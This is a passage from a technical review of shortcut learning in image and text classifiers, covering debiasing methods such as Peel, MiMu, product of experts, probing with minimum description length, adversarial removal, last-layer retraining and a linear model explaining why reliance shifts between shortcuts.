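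2. Train another small layer to recognise which kind of edit an image has had. Its errors do not change the shared network, since that could teach the network to encode the shortcuts more strongly.
3. For a new image, combine the final layers' scores, giving more weight to those that match the predicted kind of edit.

The method uses separate layers because edits can conflict. Stylizing an image, for example, can make its watermark easier to see. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the combined gap to 5.9, with an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it improved all five measures of watermark, texture and background reliance. A version with a single final layer trained on all the edits did about as well on the overall watermark drop, but its carton gap was 18 points instead of 10 and its background gap was 5.1 instead of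 3.8.

The method doesn't need shortcut labels for training, but its users need to know what the shortcuts are and how to edit them. On UrbanCars, the researchers also used exact outlines of the cars and objects, and decided when to stop training by checking validation images labelled for both shortcuts. They acknowledge that the method may amplify shortcuts that nobody has listed, and recommend having people look for shortcuts first.

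### Removing both UrbanCars shortcuts

In 2026, Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and compared a wider set of methods, with three training runs each. The last two columns show how often a prediction changed when Alavi swapped the background or the object and kept the car the same. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy | Changed by background swap | Changed by object swap |
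|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.3 ± 0.5 | 10.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 20.0% ± 1.3 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Sebra | 3.8 ± 2.6 | 14.8 ± 8.0 | 23.2 ± 7.3 | 60.3% ± 12.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Just Train Twice | 1.2 ± 3.3 | 16.4 ± 4.7 | 16.5 ± 4.1 | 71.2% ± 4.6 | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 4.3 ± 1.1 | 10.7 ± 1.2 | 80.5% ± 1.6 | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| ShortcutProbe | 3.1 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 2.9 ± 1.1 | 88.5% ± 0.4 | 5.6% | 3.0% |
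| Peel, hand-listed edits | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | −0.5 ± 0.3 | 94.1% ± 0.4 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Sebra, a method that needs no shortcut labels for training, roughly halved the background gap while the object gap rose from 10.1 to 14.8. With a standard deviation of 8 points over three runs, that rise could easily be chance. Just Train Twice shows the same pattern a little more clearly. But swapping the object changed only 13.7% of its predictions, compared with 18.0% under ordinary training, so its wider object gap doesn't show that it relied more on the object overall. As with the label-based methods, part of the increase probably came from losing the background as a useful cue.

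ShortcutProbe and Peel show that debiasing doesn't always shift reliance to another shortcut. ShortcutProbe uses held-out images with class labels to find directions in the model's internal representation that act as shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to avoid them. It had an advantage on UrbanCars because the held-out images were balanced, so neither shortcut predicted the label. On the two Spawrious datasets, where the held-out data had the same shortcuts as the training data, it did no better than ordinary training, but it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.8% to 82.4%.

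Peel, Alavi's own method, starts with a list of possible edits. It applies each one to held-out images and measures how much the model's scores change, compared with harmless edits such as flipping or cropping. It then checks 50 examples of each influential edit and drops any edit that too often changes the thing being classified. Finally, it retrains the model on edited images, with a penalty when an edit changes the model's prediction. It repeats these steps until no remaining edit changes the scores more than the harmless ones do.

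On UrbanCars, Peel kept the background and object swaps and rejected a deliberately bad edit that swapped the car without changing the label. After retraining, the background and object swaps changed at most 1% of the model's predictions. This is direct evidence that the model had almost stopped using both shortcuts, but Peel had exact edits for both from the start.

Without such edits, the results were weaker. In another version, AI models compared images that were hard for the classifier with ones it classified confidently and correctly, proposed shortcuts, and edited the images. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars reached 72.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The main problem was the editing, as only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background on the datasets where Alavi could check. On CelebA, this version scored 42.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

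### Editing only some of the shortcuts

Alavi also tested edits that cover only some of the shortcuts. One dataset is Waterbirds with a watermark added as a second shortcut. The table shows accuracy after training with different edits, including accuracy on images where only one of the two shortcuts is misleading.

| Edited in training | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Worst group |
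|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not listed | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not listed | 85.8% |
| Both | not listed | not listed | 98.2% |

Editing one shortcut raised worst-group accuracy by 19 to 27 points but increased errors tied to the other shortcut by 4 to 6 points. If worst-group accuracy matters most, editing one shortcut was clearly better than editing none.

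Accuracy losses were larger when the core feature was hard to learn. In another experiment, small networks learned to tell cats from dogs in images with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on data like the training data and 0% in the worst group. Alavi trained models with all 16 combinations of edited and unedited shortcuts. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when an edit removed a shortcut that pointed to the right answer while an unedited one pointed to the wrong answer. With all four shortcuts edited, worst-group accuracy reached 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

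When images had eight shortcuts, editing only four of them lowered the model's accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four could mislead it. Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not teach the model to ignore shortcuts in general.

Having many shortcuts also makes each one harder to detect. When Alavi changed one of the eight at a time, predictions rarely changed, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions therefore found no shortcuts in three of five runs, even though the model relied on them together. A test that measured changes in the model's scores found all eight.

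Bad edits cause problems too. In the Waterbirds experiment with the watermark, Alavi deliberately edited some images to show the wrong species but kept their original labels. When only the background was edited, a 5% rate of these mistakes lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The model learned to rely less on the bird, and it could still use the unedited watermark. The mistakes did less harm when both shortcuts were edited.

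### Reducing unlisted shortcuts

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce reliance on several shortcuts without a list of them. Their method trains two copies of a transformer. The first copy's loss adds a penalty for confident mistakes. The second copy learns from the correct labels and the first copy's output probabilities, while the method randomly hides 10–20% of the positions it can attend to, in order to stop it from depending on one small region. Another loss term keeps its attention to the remaining positions close to the first copy's.

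The test used photos from nine broad ImageNet classes, with a different watermark for each class added to the training images. The watermarks varied in size, colour and position.

| Method | Ordinary validation | Random backgrounds | Random watermarks | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 98.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MiMu | 97.8% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

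MiMu raised accuracy on all three shortcut tests by 3 to 7 points with almost no loss on ordinary images, so there was no sign of a trade-off between background and watermark. Accuracy on the shortcut tests was still far below 98%, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs.

The method did show a trade-off in text. On PAWS, the set of question pairs with high word overlap, it raised BERT's accuracy on non-duplicates from 23.2% to 54.6% but lowered it on duplicates from 85.2% to 69.8%. The model had become less likely to label any overlapping pair a duplicate, which is consistent with a partly reversed shortcut.

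## Is the shortcut still encoded inside the debiased model?

A debiased model that does well on HANS may still encode word overlap in its internal representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this with probes and found that most debiased models encoded the targeted shortcut more clearly than ordinary models did. This doesn't prove that the models still used the shortcut, but later training could make them rely on it again.

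### Measuring extractability

A probe for word overlap takes the frozen model's vector for a sentence pair and predicts whether every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

The probe's accuracy can be misleading because a flexible probe can memorise its training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, give an example with part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. Using the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, a probe predicted the real tags with 93.7% accuracy. When each word had a randomly chosen tag, the probe's accuracy was 96.3%.

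Their alternative also counts how much effort the probe needs. Suppose that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending it costs −log₂ p bits, which is almost nothing when the probe is confident and right.
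4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all *n* labels.

The total number of bits is an estimate of the minimum description length. The compression ratio compares it with the cost of sending everything uncompressed:

compression = n log₂ K / total bits sent

A ratio of 1 means the probe didn't help. A higher ratio means the probe learned to predict the feature accurately from few examples, so the feature is easier to extract. In the ELMo example, compression was 29.5 for the real tags and 16.9 for the random ones. For a yes-or-no feature, an uncompressed label takes one bit, so a ratio of 3.2 means about 0.31 bits per label and 4.9 means about 0.20.

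### Debiasing made overlap easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov built probes for three features: full word overlap, hypotheses that are subsequences of the premise, and negative words such as "nobody" and "never" in the hypothesis or claim. Each probe's data had equal numbers of examples with and without the feature. They trained BERT with the product of experts, the debiased focal loss (the stronger form of reweighting) and confidence regularization, which softens the training targets. The bias-only model used either a named shortcut or a weak learner. They trained each model with five random seeds.

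The table shows average MNLI results for six of the eight debiased models. The HANS columns give accuracy on the non-entailed examples that match each probe.

| Training method and bias-only model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, no training on MNLI | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
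| Product, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Confidence regularization, BERT on 2,000 examples | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Product, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary training on MNLI had already made overlap easier to extract than it was in pretrained BERT, and all eight debiasing methods made it easier still, as measured by compression. The increase was mostly specific to the shortcut. When Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine other linguistic properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural, average compression was about the same in the debiased models as in the ordinary one.

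They also varied the strength of a single method by raising the focal loss's γ from 1 to 4. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequences. This is better evidence than a comparison between methods, because only one setting changed.

There were exceptions on SNLI. Confidence regularization raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap examples from 48.4% to 62.0%, but compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. Focal loss with TinyBERT also raised accuracy and lowered compression.

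Results for negation were mixed. On MNLI, all seven debiased models had higher compression than the ordinary model (2.60 to 2.85, compared with 2.42), but accuracy on the hard examples barely changed, and the correlation between compression and improvement was −0.26. On FEVER, compression rose from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, and some of these increases were smaller than the variation between runs.

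Across all combinations of probe and dataset, six of the seven correlations were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. Each is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.81 with six models or 0.71 with eight. The evidence that debiasing usually raised compression is therefore stronger than the evidence that the most successful methods raised it most.

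### Does the model use what it encodes?

A model may need to detect overlap to discount it. For example, it could learn to check word order more carefully when the two sentences share all their words. A model that has reversed the shortcut also needs to detect overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov's HANS scores cover only the non-entailed half, so they can't distinguish a model that checks word order more carefully from one that has reversed the shortcut.

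Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that overlap and negation should stay encoded because they are part of the evidence. They distinguish two properties of a feature:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were changed, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

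Negation often has high necessity for contradiction, since deleting "not" can change the correct answer, but it has low sufficiency. Final punctuation is usually neither necessary nor sufficient. A good model should ignore the punctuation but interpret the negation together with the rest of the sentence.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the debiased model still encodes the shortcut, using RoBERTa-large on MNLI. They created an irrelevant shortcut by adding "!!" to hypotheses so that it usually appeared with the neutral label. The table shows compression for the two features.

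| Training method | Word overlap | Added punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Balancing the data made punctuation much harder to extract but left overlap about as easy to extract as before, as expected. The other two methods fit the theory less well. Product of experts lowered compression for punctuation only slightly, and focal loss didn't lower it at all. The theory also better explains why overlap stays in the representation than why some methods make it easier to extract.

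In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly removed the directions in the representation from which a linear classifier could predict word overlap. Once overlap was hard to extract, accuracy fell sharply on non-entailed examples with high overlap. Removing information about punctuation in the same way had little effect. The information about overlap was therefore useful for the task. However, they trained new classifiers after each removal, so the experiment doesn't show how the original output layer used that information.

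### Testing use by intervention

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports similar probing scores whether or not the training task required the linguistic property being probed. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore proposes removing a property from the representation and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

Later work shows that a probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model uses the probed information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes found little information about the count in them. In the final layer, probes could accurately predict the count from the object vectors, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer.

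Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used interventions to trace a shortcut through GPT-2. They added one actor's name to some positive movie reviews and another's to some negative ones, altering about 0.3% of the training set, and then trained the model to classify reviews by sentiment. When a test review named the actor linked to the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell by 33 points on average.

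To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model on a review with the actor's name and on a copy with a neutral name. They then reran the original review, replacing one component's output with its output from the neutral copy. The prediction changed most when that component was one of a few late attention heads, which move information between words. These heads relied on information about the name from earlier layers.

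Switching off the heads in one model reduced the average accuracy drop from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than a point. Most of the remaining effect was on negative reviews that named the "positive" actor, where accuracy was still 11 points lower than with the original name. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for those that are switched off. Their model had not been debiased, but the same test could show whether a debiased model still uses overlap.

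### Can a new output layer bring the shortcut back?

Even if a debiased model doesn't use a shortcut, someone may later retrain it on data where the shortcut predicts the label. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this situation with gender bias. They trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using several kinds of debiased training data. They then replaced the output layer and trained only the new layer on the original, biased data.

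The bias measure in the next table correlates the share of women in each occupation with the difference between the model's accuracy on women and on men in that occupation. A value of zero means no linear relation between the two.

| Training data | Gender compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Women and men balanced by subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
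| Women and men balanced by oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling had reduced the bias most, but almost all of it came back with the new output layer. Gender was still easy to extract from the subsampled model, so Orgad and colleagues call the debiasing superficial. When they removed gendered words instead, the new layer caused almost no increase in bias on this measure, but that method had barely reduced it.

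The result depends on the measure of bias, since another measure stayed low after subsampling, rising only from 1.22 to 1.32. Compression also predicted most of the bias measures better after retraining than before it. These results concern gender rather than word overlap, and Mendelson and Belinkov didn't retrain their models' output layers. Still, the results show that low bias in a model's predictions can depend heavily on its output layer.

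### Can training remove the shortcut from the representation?

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tried to remove hypothesis artifacts with an adversary, a second classifier that predicts the NLI label from the hypothesis's vector alone. The adversary is trained to improve its predictions. The encoder that produces the vector is trained to make those predictions worse and to help the main classifier, which takes both sentences as input.

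When InferSent, an older recurrent model, was trained on SNLI against an adversary, the adversary became inaccurate, as intended, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But a new hypothesis-only classifier trained on the frozen encoder did almost as well as one trained on an encoder that had never faced an adversary. The encoder still represented the artifacts, but in a form that particular adversary could not detect.

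The artifacts may be hard to remove because they are already in the word vectors the encoder receives. Even when the encoder had random weights, a hypothesis-only classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. A second method, training the encoder on deliberately mismatched premises, removed more of the artifacts but lowered ordinary accuracy to 78.3% and accuracy on the hard examples from 68.0% to 55.6%.

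Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) used up to 20 adversaries at once in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, new linear classifiers reached 62% accuracy when the model had been trained against one adversary and 53% when it had been trained against 20. The bias was easier to remove from smaller vectors. However, when the model had been trained against ten linear adversaries, a non-linear classifier still reached 66%, the same accuracy that linear classifiers reached without adversarial training.

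Partial removal seemed to help. Averaged over SNLI and 12 other datasets, accuracy rose by 2.5 points with 20 adversaries, compared with 1.2 points for a product of experts. But most of this advantage came from two datasets, and without them the gains were about 0.6 points with the adversaries and 0.5 points with the product of experts.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left the shortcut in the representation and changed only how the output layer used it. They trained a model normally, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small held-out set in which all groups were equally common.

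This works only if ordinary training has already taught the model the core feature. On Waterbirds, replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised an ordinary model's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. A model trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the same grey images, so the ordinary model had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. Pretraining on ImageNet may explain part of this, although results were similar on other datasets without pretraining.

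| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI, grouped by label and negation | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The gains were largest on images. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy stayed 3 points below Group DRO's. Ravuru and Srivastava's later attempt on MNLI didn't improve robustness, so the result on negation may not extend to other shortcuts or ways of balancing the data.

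Retraining the last layer also can't recover a core feature that the model hasn't learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that combined a simple digit (the shortcut) with a photo of a car or truck (the core feature). When the digit predicted the label in every training image, a new last layer could not reliably distinguish cars from trucks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy on realistic medical data, but the models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

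## Why does reliance move instead of disappearing?

Reliance can move for three reasons. First, a bias-only model may overestimate or underestimate how well its shortcut predicts the label, and it doesn't correct for other shortcuts. Second, when two shortcuts favor different labels and the model stops using one, the other can have more influence on the prediction. Third, reweighting the training examples to make one shortcut less predictive can make another more predictive.

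A simple additive model is enough to derive all three. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels and that a feature points to the correct one with probability *p*. The feature then gives evidence of ln(p / (1 − p)), its log-odds, for the label it points to. If the features are independent given the label, their evidence adds up:

total evidence for a label = c + s1 + s2

Here *c* comes from the core feature, and s1 and s2 come from two shortcuts. Each term is positive if its feature points to the label in question and negative if it points to the other label. In the examples below, the core feature matches the correct label 85% of the time, shortcut 1 90% and shortcut 2 80%, so the terms have sizes of 1.735, 2.197 and 1.386.

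### Cancelling a shortcut too much or too little

Suppose that a bias-only model states shortcut 1 at *a* times its true strength. The product of experts trains the main model until the two together match the total evidence:

main model + a·s1 = c + s1 + s2

main model = c + (1 − a)s1 + s2

If *a* is exactly 1, shortcut 1 disappears from the main model. If the bias-only model is only 80% confident in the shortcut (*a* = 0.63), +0.81 of the original 2.20 remains. If it is 95% confident (*a* = 1.34), the remainder is −0.75, which means the main model uses the shortcut in reverse.

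Shortcut 2 keeps its full weight whatever *a* is, unless it always agrees with shortcut 1. In that case, the total includes their shared evidence only once, so cancelling one shortcut cancels both.

Calibrating the bias-only model brings *a* closer to 1. Xiong and colleagues tried two calibration methods before training BERT with the product. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's scores, and therefore *a*, by a single number. Dirichlet calibration can adjust each label separately. The table shows averages of five runs, and a lower calibration error is better.

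| Calibration | Overlap model's error | MNLI | HANS | Claim-only model's error | FEVER | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 82.8% | 68.1% | 7.1 | 84.0% | 62.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.7 | 83.9% | 69.1% | 6.2 | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Dirichlet | 4.5 | 84.1% | 70.7% | 1.7 | 87.1% | 65.9% |

The gain of 3.9 points on the Symmetric set is well outside the variation between runs. The gain of 2.6 points on HANS could be due to chance, since the uncalibrated runs had a standard deviation of 3.4.

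Xiong and colleagues also prove that, once calibration error passes a threshold, the more miscalibrated the bias-only model is, the less often the ideal main model agrees with the core feature. In the additive model, leaving shortcut 2 aside, there is a threshold because the leftover term (1 − a)s1 changes an answer only if it is larger than *c*. In the running example, *a* would have to be below 0.21 or above 1.79. With a weaker core feature, a smaller error would be enough to change an answer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is why calibration gave inconsistent gains on images, where people rarely dispute the correct label.

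A shortcut may be more reliable on some examples than on others, as in Clark and colleagues' Dependent test, so being calibrated on average is not enough.

### Losing a shortcut's support

Alavi analyses training edits that neutralise some shortcuts and miss others. In the additive model, randomising a shortcut in every training example reduces its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A product of experts with *a* = 1 does the same. The model answers correctly if the sum of the remaining terms, which Alavi calls the margin, is positive.

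The table gives the margins for the running example when the core feature points to the correct label.

| Neutralised | Neither misleads | Only shortcut 1 misleads | Only shortcut 2 misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.32 | 0.92 | 2.55 | −1.85 |
| Shortcut 2 | 3.93 | −0.46 | 3.93 | −0.46 |
| Shortcut 1 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

An ordinarily trained model classifies an example correctly when only shortcut 1 is misleading, because the core feature and shortcut 2 together outweigh it. Neutralising shortcut 2 lowers the margin on these examples from +0.92 to −0.46, so the model gets them wrong even though its weight for shortcut 1 is unchanged. Neutralising shortcut 1 instead lets the model classify every group correctly, because the core feature alone outweighs shortcut 2.

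Alavi proves that this pattern holds generally in the linear model. Neutralising a shortcut that points to the correct label makes a right answer wrong exactly when the old margin was positive and no larger than the shortcut's strength. The lowest margin across all groups always rises, so worst-group accuracy can't fall, but it may not improve. In the table, neutralising shortcut 2 raises the lowest margin from −1.85 to −0.46, but a negative margin is still a wrong answer. Accuracy falls in one group and rises in none.

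Debiasing also doesn't have to neutralise every shortcut. The model classifies all groups correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, and neutralising the strongest shortcuts first is the quickest way to reach that point.

### A wider gap or greater use?

In this example, flipping shortcut 1 changes the model's score by 4.39 whether or not shortcut 2 has been neutralised, so by that measure the model uses shortcut 1 as much as before. But the accuracy gap for shortcut 1 widens, because the same change in score now changes some answers that it did not change before.

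A model's answers can also agree with a shortcut more often after debiasing even if the shortcut's weight stays the same. Suppose the core feature and the two shortcuts vary independently. Before debiasing, the model gives whichever label at least two of the three features support, so its answer agrees with shortcut 1 in 75% of cases. Once shortcut 2 is gone, shortcut 1 outweighs the core feature, so the answer always agrees with shortcut 1.

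This may explain much of what Ravichander and colleagues saw in their tasks with a hidden shortcut. If a model hasn't learned the core feature, its answers depend entirely on the stronger shortcut. Once that shortcut is neutralised, they depend entirely on the weaker one, and agreement with the weaker one rises from 50% to 100%. That fits the two tasks BERT had not learned at all. But with reweighting, agreement also rose sharply on a task BERT had learned perfectly, so losing the stronger shortcut can't be the whole explanation. The reweighted model may have learned the core feature less well.

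An accuracy gap alone can't separate these cases, which is why the wider gaps on UrbanCars didn't always mean greater reliance.

### Does the linear model describe deep networks?

The derivation assumes a linear classifier, unlimited data, no regularisation and features that are independent given the label. It also assumes that all the targeted shortcuts are randomised at once in every training example. In simulations where Alavi edited only half of the examples, the targeted shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

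Alavi also derives the same additive rule for training data in which the core feature and the remaining shortcuts always predict the correct label. On such data, a linear model trained for long enough approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two labels. Each feature's strength then depends on its size in the input rather than on how often it is right.

The main test in deep networks used the cat and dog pictures with four added shortcuts. Alavi compared accuracy before and after editing one more shortcut. The 512 comparisons covered every starting set of edits and every combination of misleading shortcuts. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of the significant changes were in the predicted direction.

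The shortcuts' effects were also close to additive. Alavi measured how much each shortcut alone moved the score on each image, then added these effects to predict accuracy when several shortcuts were misleading at once. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. This supports the idea that networks add up the evidence from each shortcut. But because Alavi measured the effects on trained networks, the result doesn't show that a shortcut's weight follows from its reliability in the training data.

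One prediction failed. Accuracy should not have changed in a group where the edits already covered every misleading shortcut, but it fell by 8.5 points. Most of that drop came with the last edit. The network was often wrong about the animal itself, and the remaining shortcut had still led to the right answer. On the Waterbirds images with an added watermark, 12 of 16 accuracies changed by at least a point, all in the predicted direction.

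### Edits that wrongly change the label

Edits that damage the core feature but keep the old label, like those in which Alavi changed the bird's species, make the core feature look unreliable. In the running example, a share δ of such edits lowers the core feature's reliability from 0.85 to

0.85(1 − δ) + 0.15δ = 0.85 − 0.7δ

If the edits neutralise only shortcut 1, the core feature still has to be more reliable than shortcut 2, whose reliability is 0.80, so the linear model can tolerate at most about 7% bad edits. If the edits neutralise both shortcuts, the core feature only has to be more reliable than chance, and the limit is 50%. Alavi's theorem gives this limit for any number of shortcuts, and the limit rises as the edits cover more of them.

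Training data is much more fragile when it contains no exceptions to a shortcut that the edits don't cover. That shortcut is then right on every example, including the badly edited ones, where the core feature is wrong. Under mild conditions, one bad edit is enough to make the ideal linear model ignore the core feature. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero within 873 training steps. One genuine exception to the uncovered shortcut gives the core feature some weight again.

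Deep networks had no such sharp limit on the cat and dog pictures. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as the share of bad edits rose to 30%. On the bird images, when the edits covered only the background, the theory first predicted that networks could tolerate 10% bad edits, but 5% already did serious damage. Alavi then extended the formula to unequal class sizes, which lowered the prediction to 3%. The new prediction fits the results, but Alavi made it after seeing them.

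### Reweighting shortcuts that depend on each other

The additive model assumes that the shortcuts are independent given the label. If they aren't, reweighting against one can make another more predictive.

Suppose shortcut 1 is right in 90% of examples. Shortcut 2 is right in 60% of those examples and 90% of the rest, or 63% overall. A calibrated bias-only model for shortcut 1 gives the correct label a probability, b_y, of 0.9 when the shortcut is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Reweighting by 1 − b_y therefore gives examples a weight of 0.1 when shortcut 1 is right and 0.9 when it is wrong.

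| Shortcut 1 | Shortcut 2 | Share before | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 54% | 0.1 | 30% |
| right | wrong | 36% | 0.1 | 20% |
| wrong | right | 9% | 0.9 | 45% |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | 0.9 | 5% |

After reweighting, shortcut 1 is right only 50% of the time, as intended, but shortcut 2 is right 75% of the time, up from 63%. When the two disagree, shortcut 1 used to be right four times as often as shortcut 2. Now shortcut 2 is right more than twice as often as shortcut 1, so a model with no other evidence would switch from shortcut 1 to shortcut 2.

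Even here, an ideal model that uses both shortcuts gives shortcut 2 the same weight as before, 1.30. The weight of shortcut 1 falls from 2.69 to 0.49, so the model follows shortcut 2 whenever the two disagree. Shortcut 1 keeps some weight because it is still informative in combination with shortcut 2, although it is no better than chance on its own. Real training may shift reliance further towards shortcut 2. When a linear model starts training with all its weights at zero, the push towards each feature depends on how well that feature alone predicts the label. Relative to the total weight of the examples, the push towards shortcut 2 nearly doubles, from 0.26 to 0.50.

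The same weights can also make shortcut 2 less accurate. If it is right in 90% of the examples where shortcut 1 is right and in 60% of the rest, the weights lower its accuracy from 87% to 75%. Reliance is therefore most likely to move when the exceptions to one shortcut tend to follow another. In MNLI, for example, giving more weight to the exceptions to word overlap also strengthens a negation cue, because about half of those exceptions contain that cue.

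Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found a similar effect on a large scale in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. They searched for weights on the training examples that would make every fairly common word equally likely to appear with each label. Such weights can be extreme. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To balance that word alone, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and anything else they had in common would become predictive.

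Reweighting the examples reduced the overall association between single words and labels in three of the four datasets (SNLI, QNLI and QQP, but not MNLI). It also strengthened associations between word pairs and labels. Serrano and colleagues then trained new models on the reweighted data and, for each word, compared accuracy on examples with its usual label and on exceptions with a different one. The models relied on single words somewhat less but still clearly favoured the usual labels, and their bias on word pairs got worse. The same was true of models without pretraining, so the bias can't have come from pretraining alone. Serrano and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety among the exceptions also contributes, since giving the few exceptions more weight doesn't add new ones for a model to learn from.

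### Why the data can't identify the shortcut

All of these calculations begin with one feature labeled as the core and the others as shortcuts. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone are not enough to determine which is which.

Their example has two features. In the training data, the first matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time. The data comes in equal parts from two sources, or environments, but the learner can't see which example came from which. Two different processes could have produced it:

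- The first feature is the core and matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. The second is a shortcut that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- The second feature is the core and matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. The first is a shortcut that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The pooled data is identical under both processes, so any method has to learn the same thing from it in both cases, and that will be wrong in at least one. Alavi calculates that, on inputs where the two features disagree, any classifier's accuracies under the two processes add up to 100%.

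Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the core feature and its colour was the shortcut. In the other, the roles were reversed. The shortcut indicated the wrong label in 90% of test images. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to find features with the same relation to the label in every environment, and it requires the environments to be specified. EIIL infers them from the predictions of a biased model.

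| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well on both datasets. EIIL treated shape as the core feature each time, which was right once.

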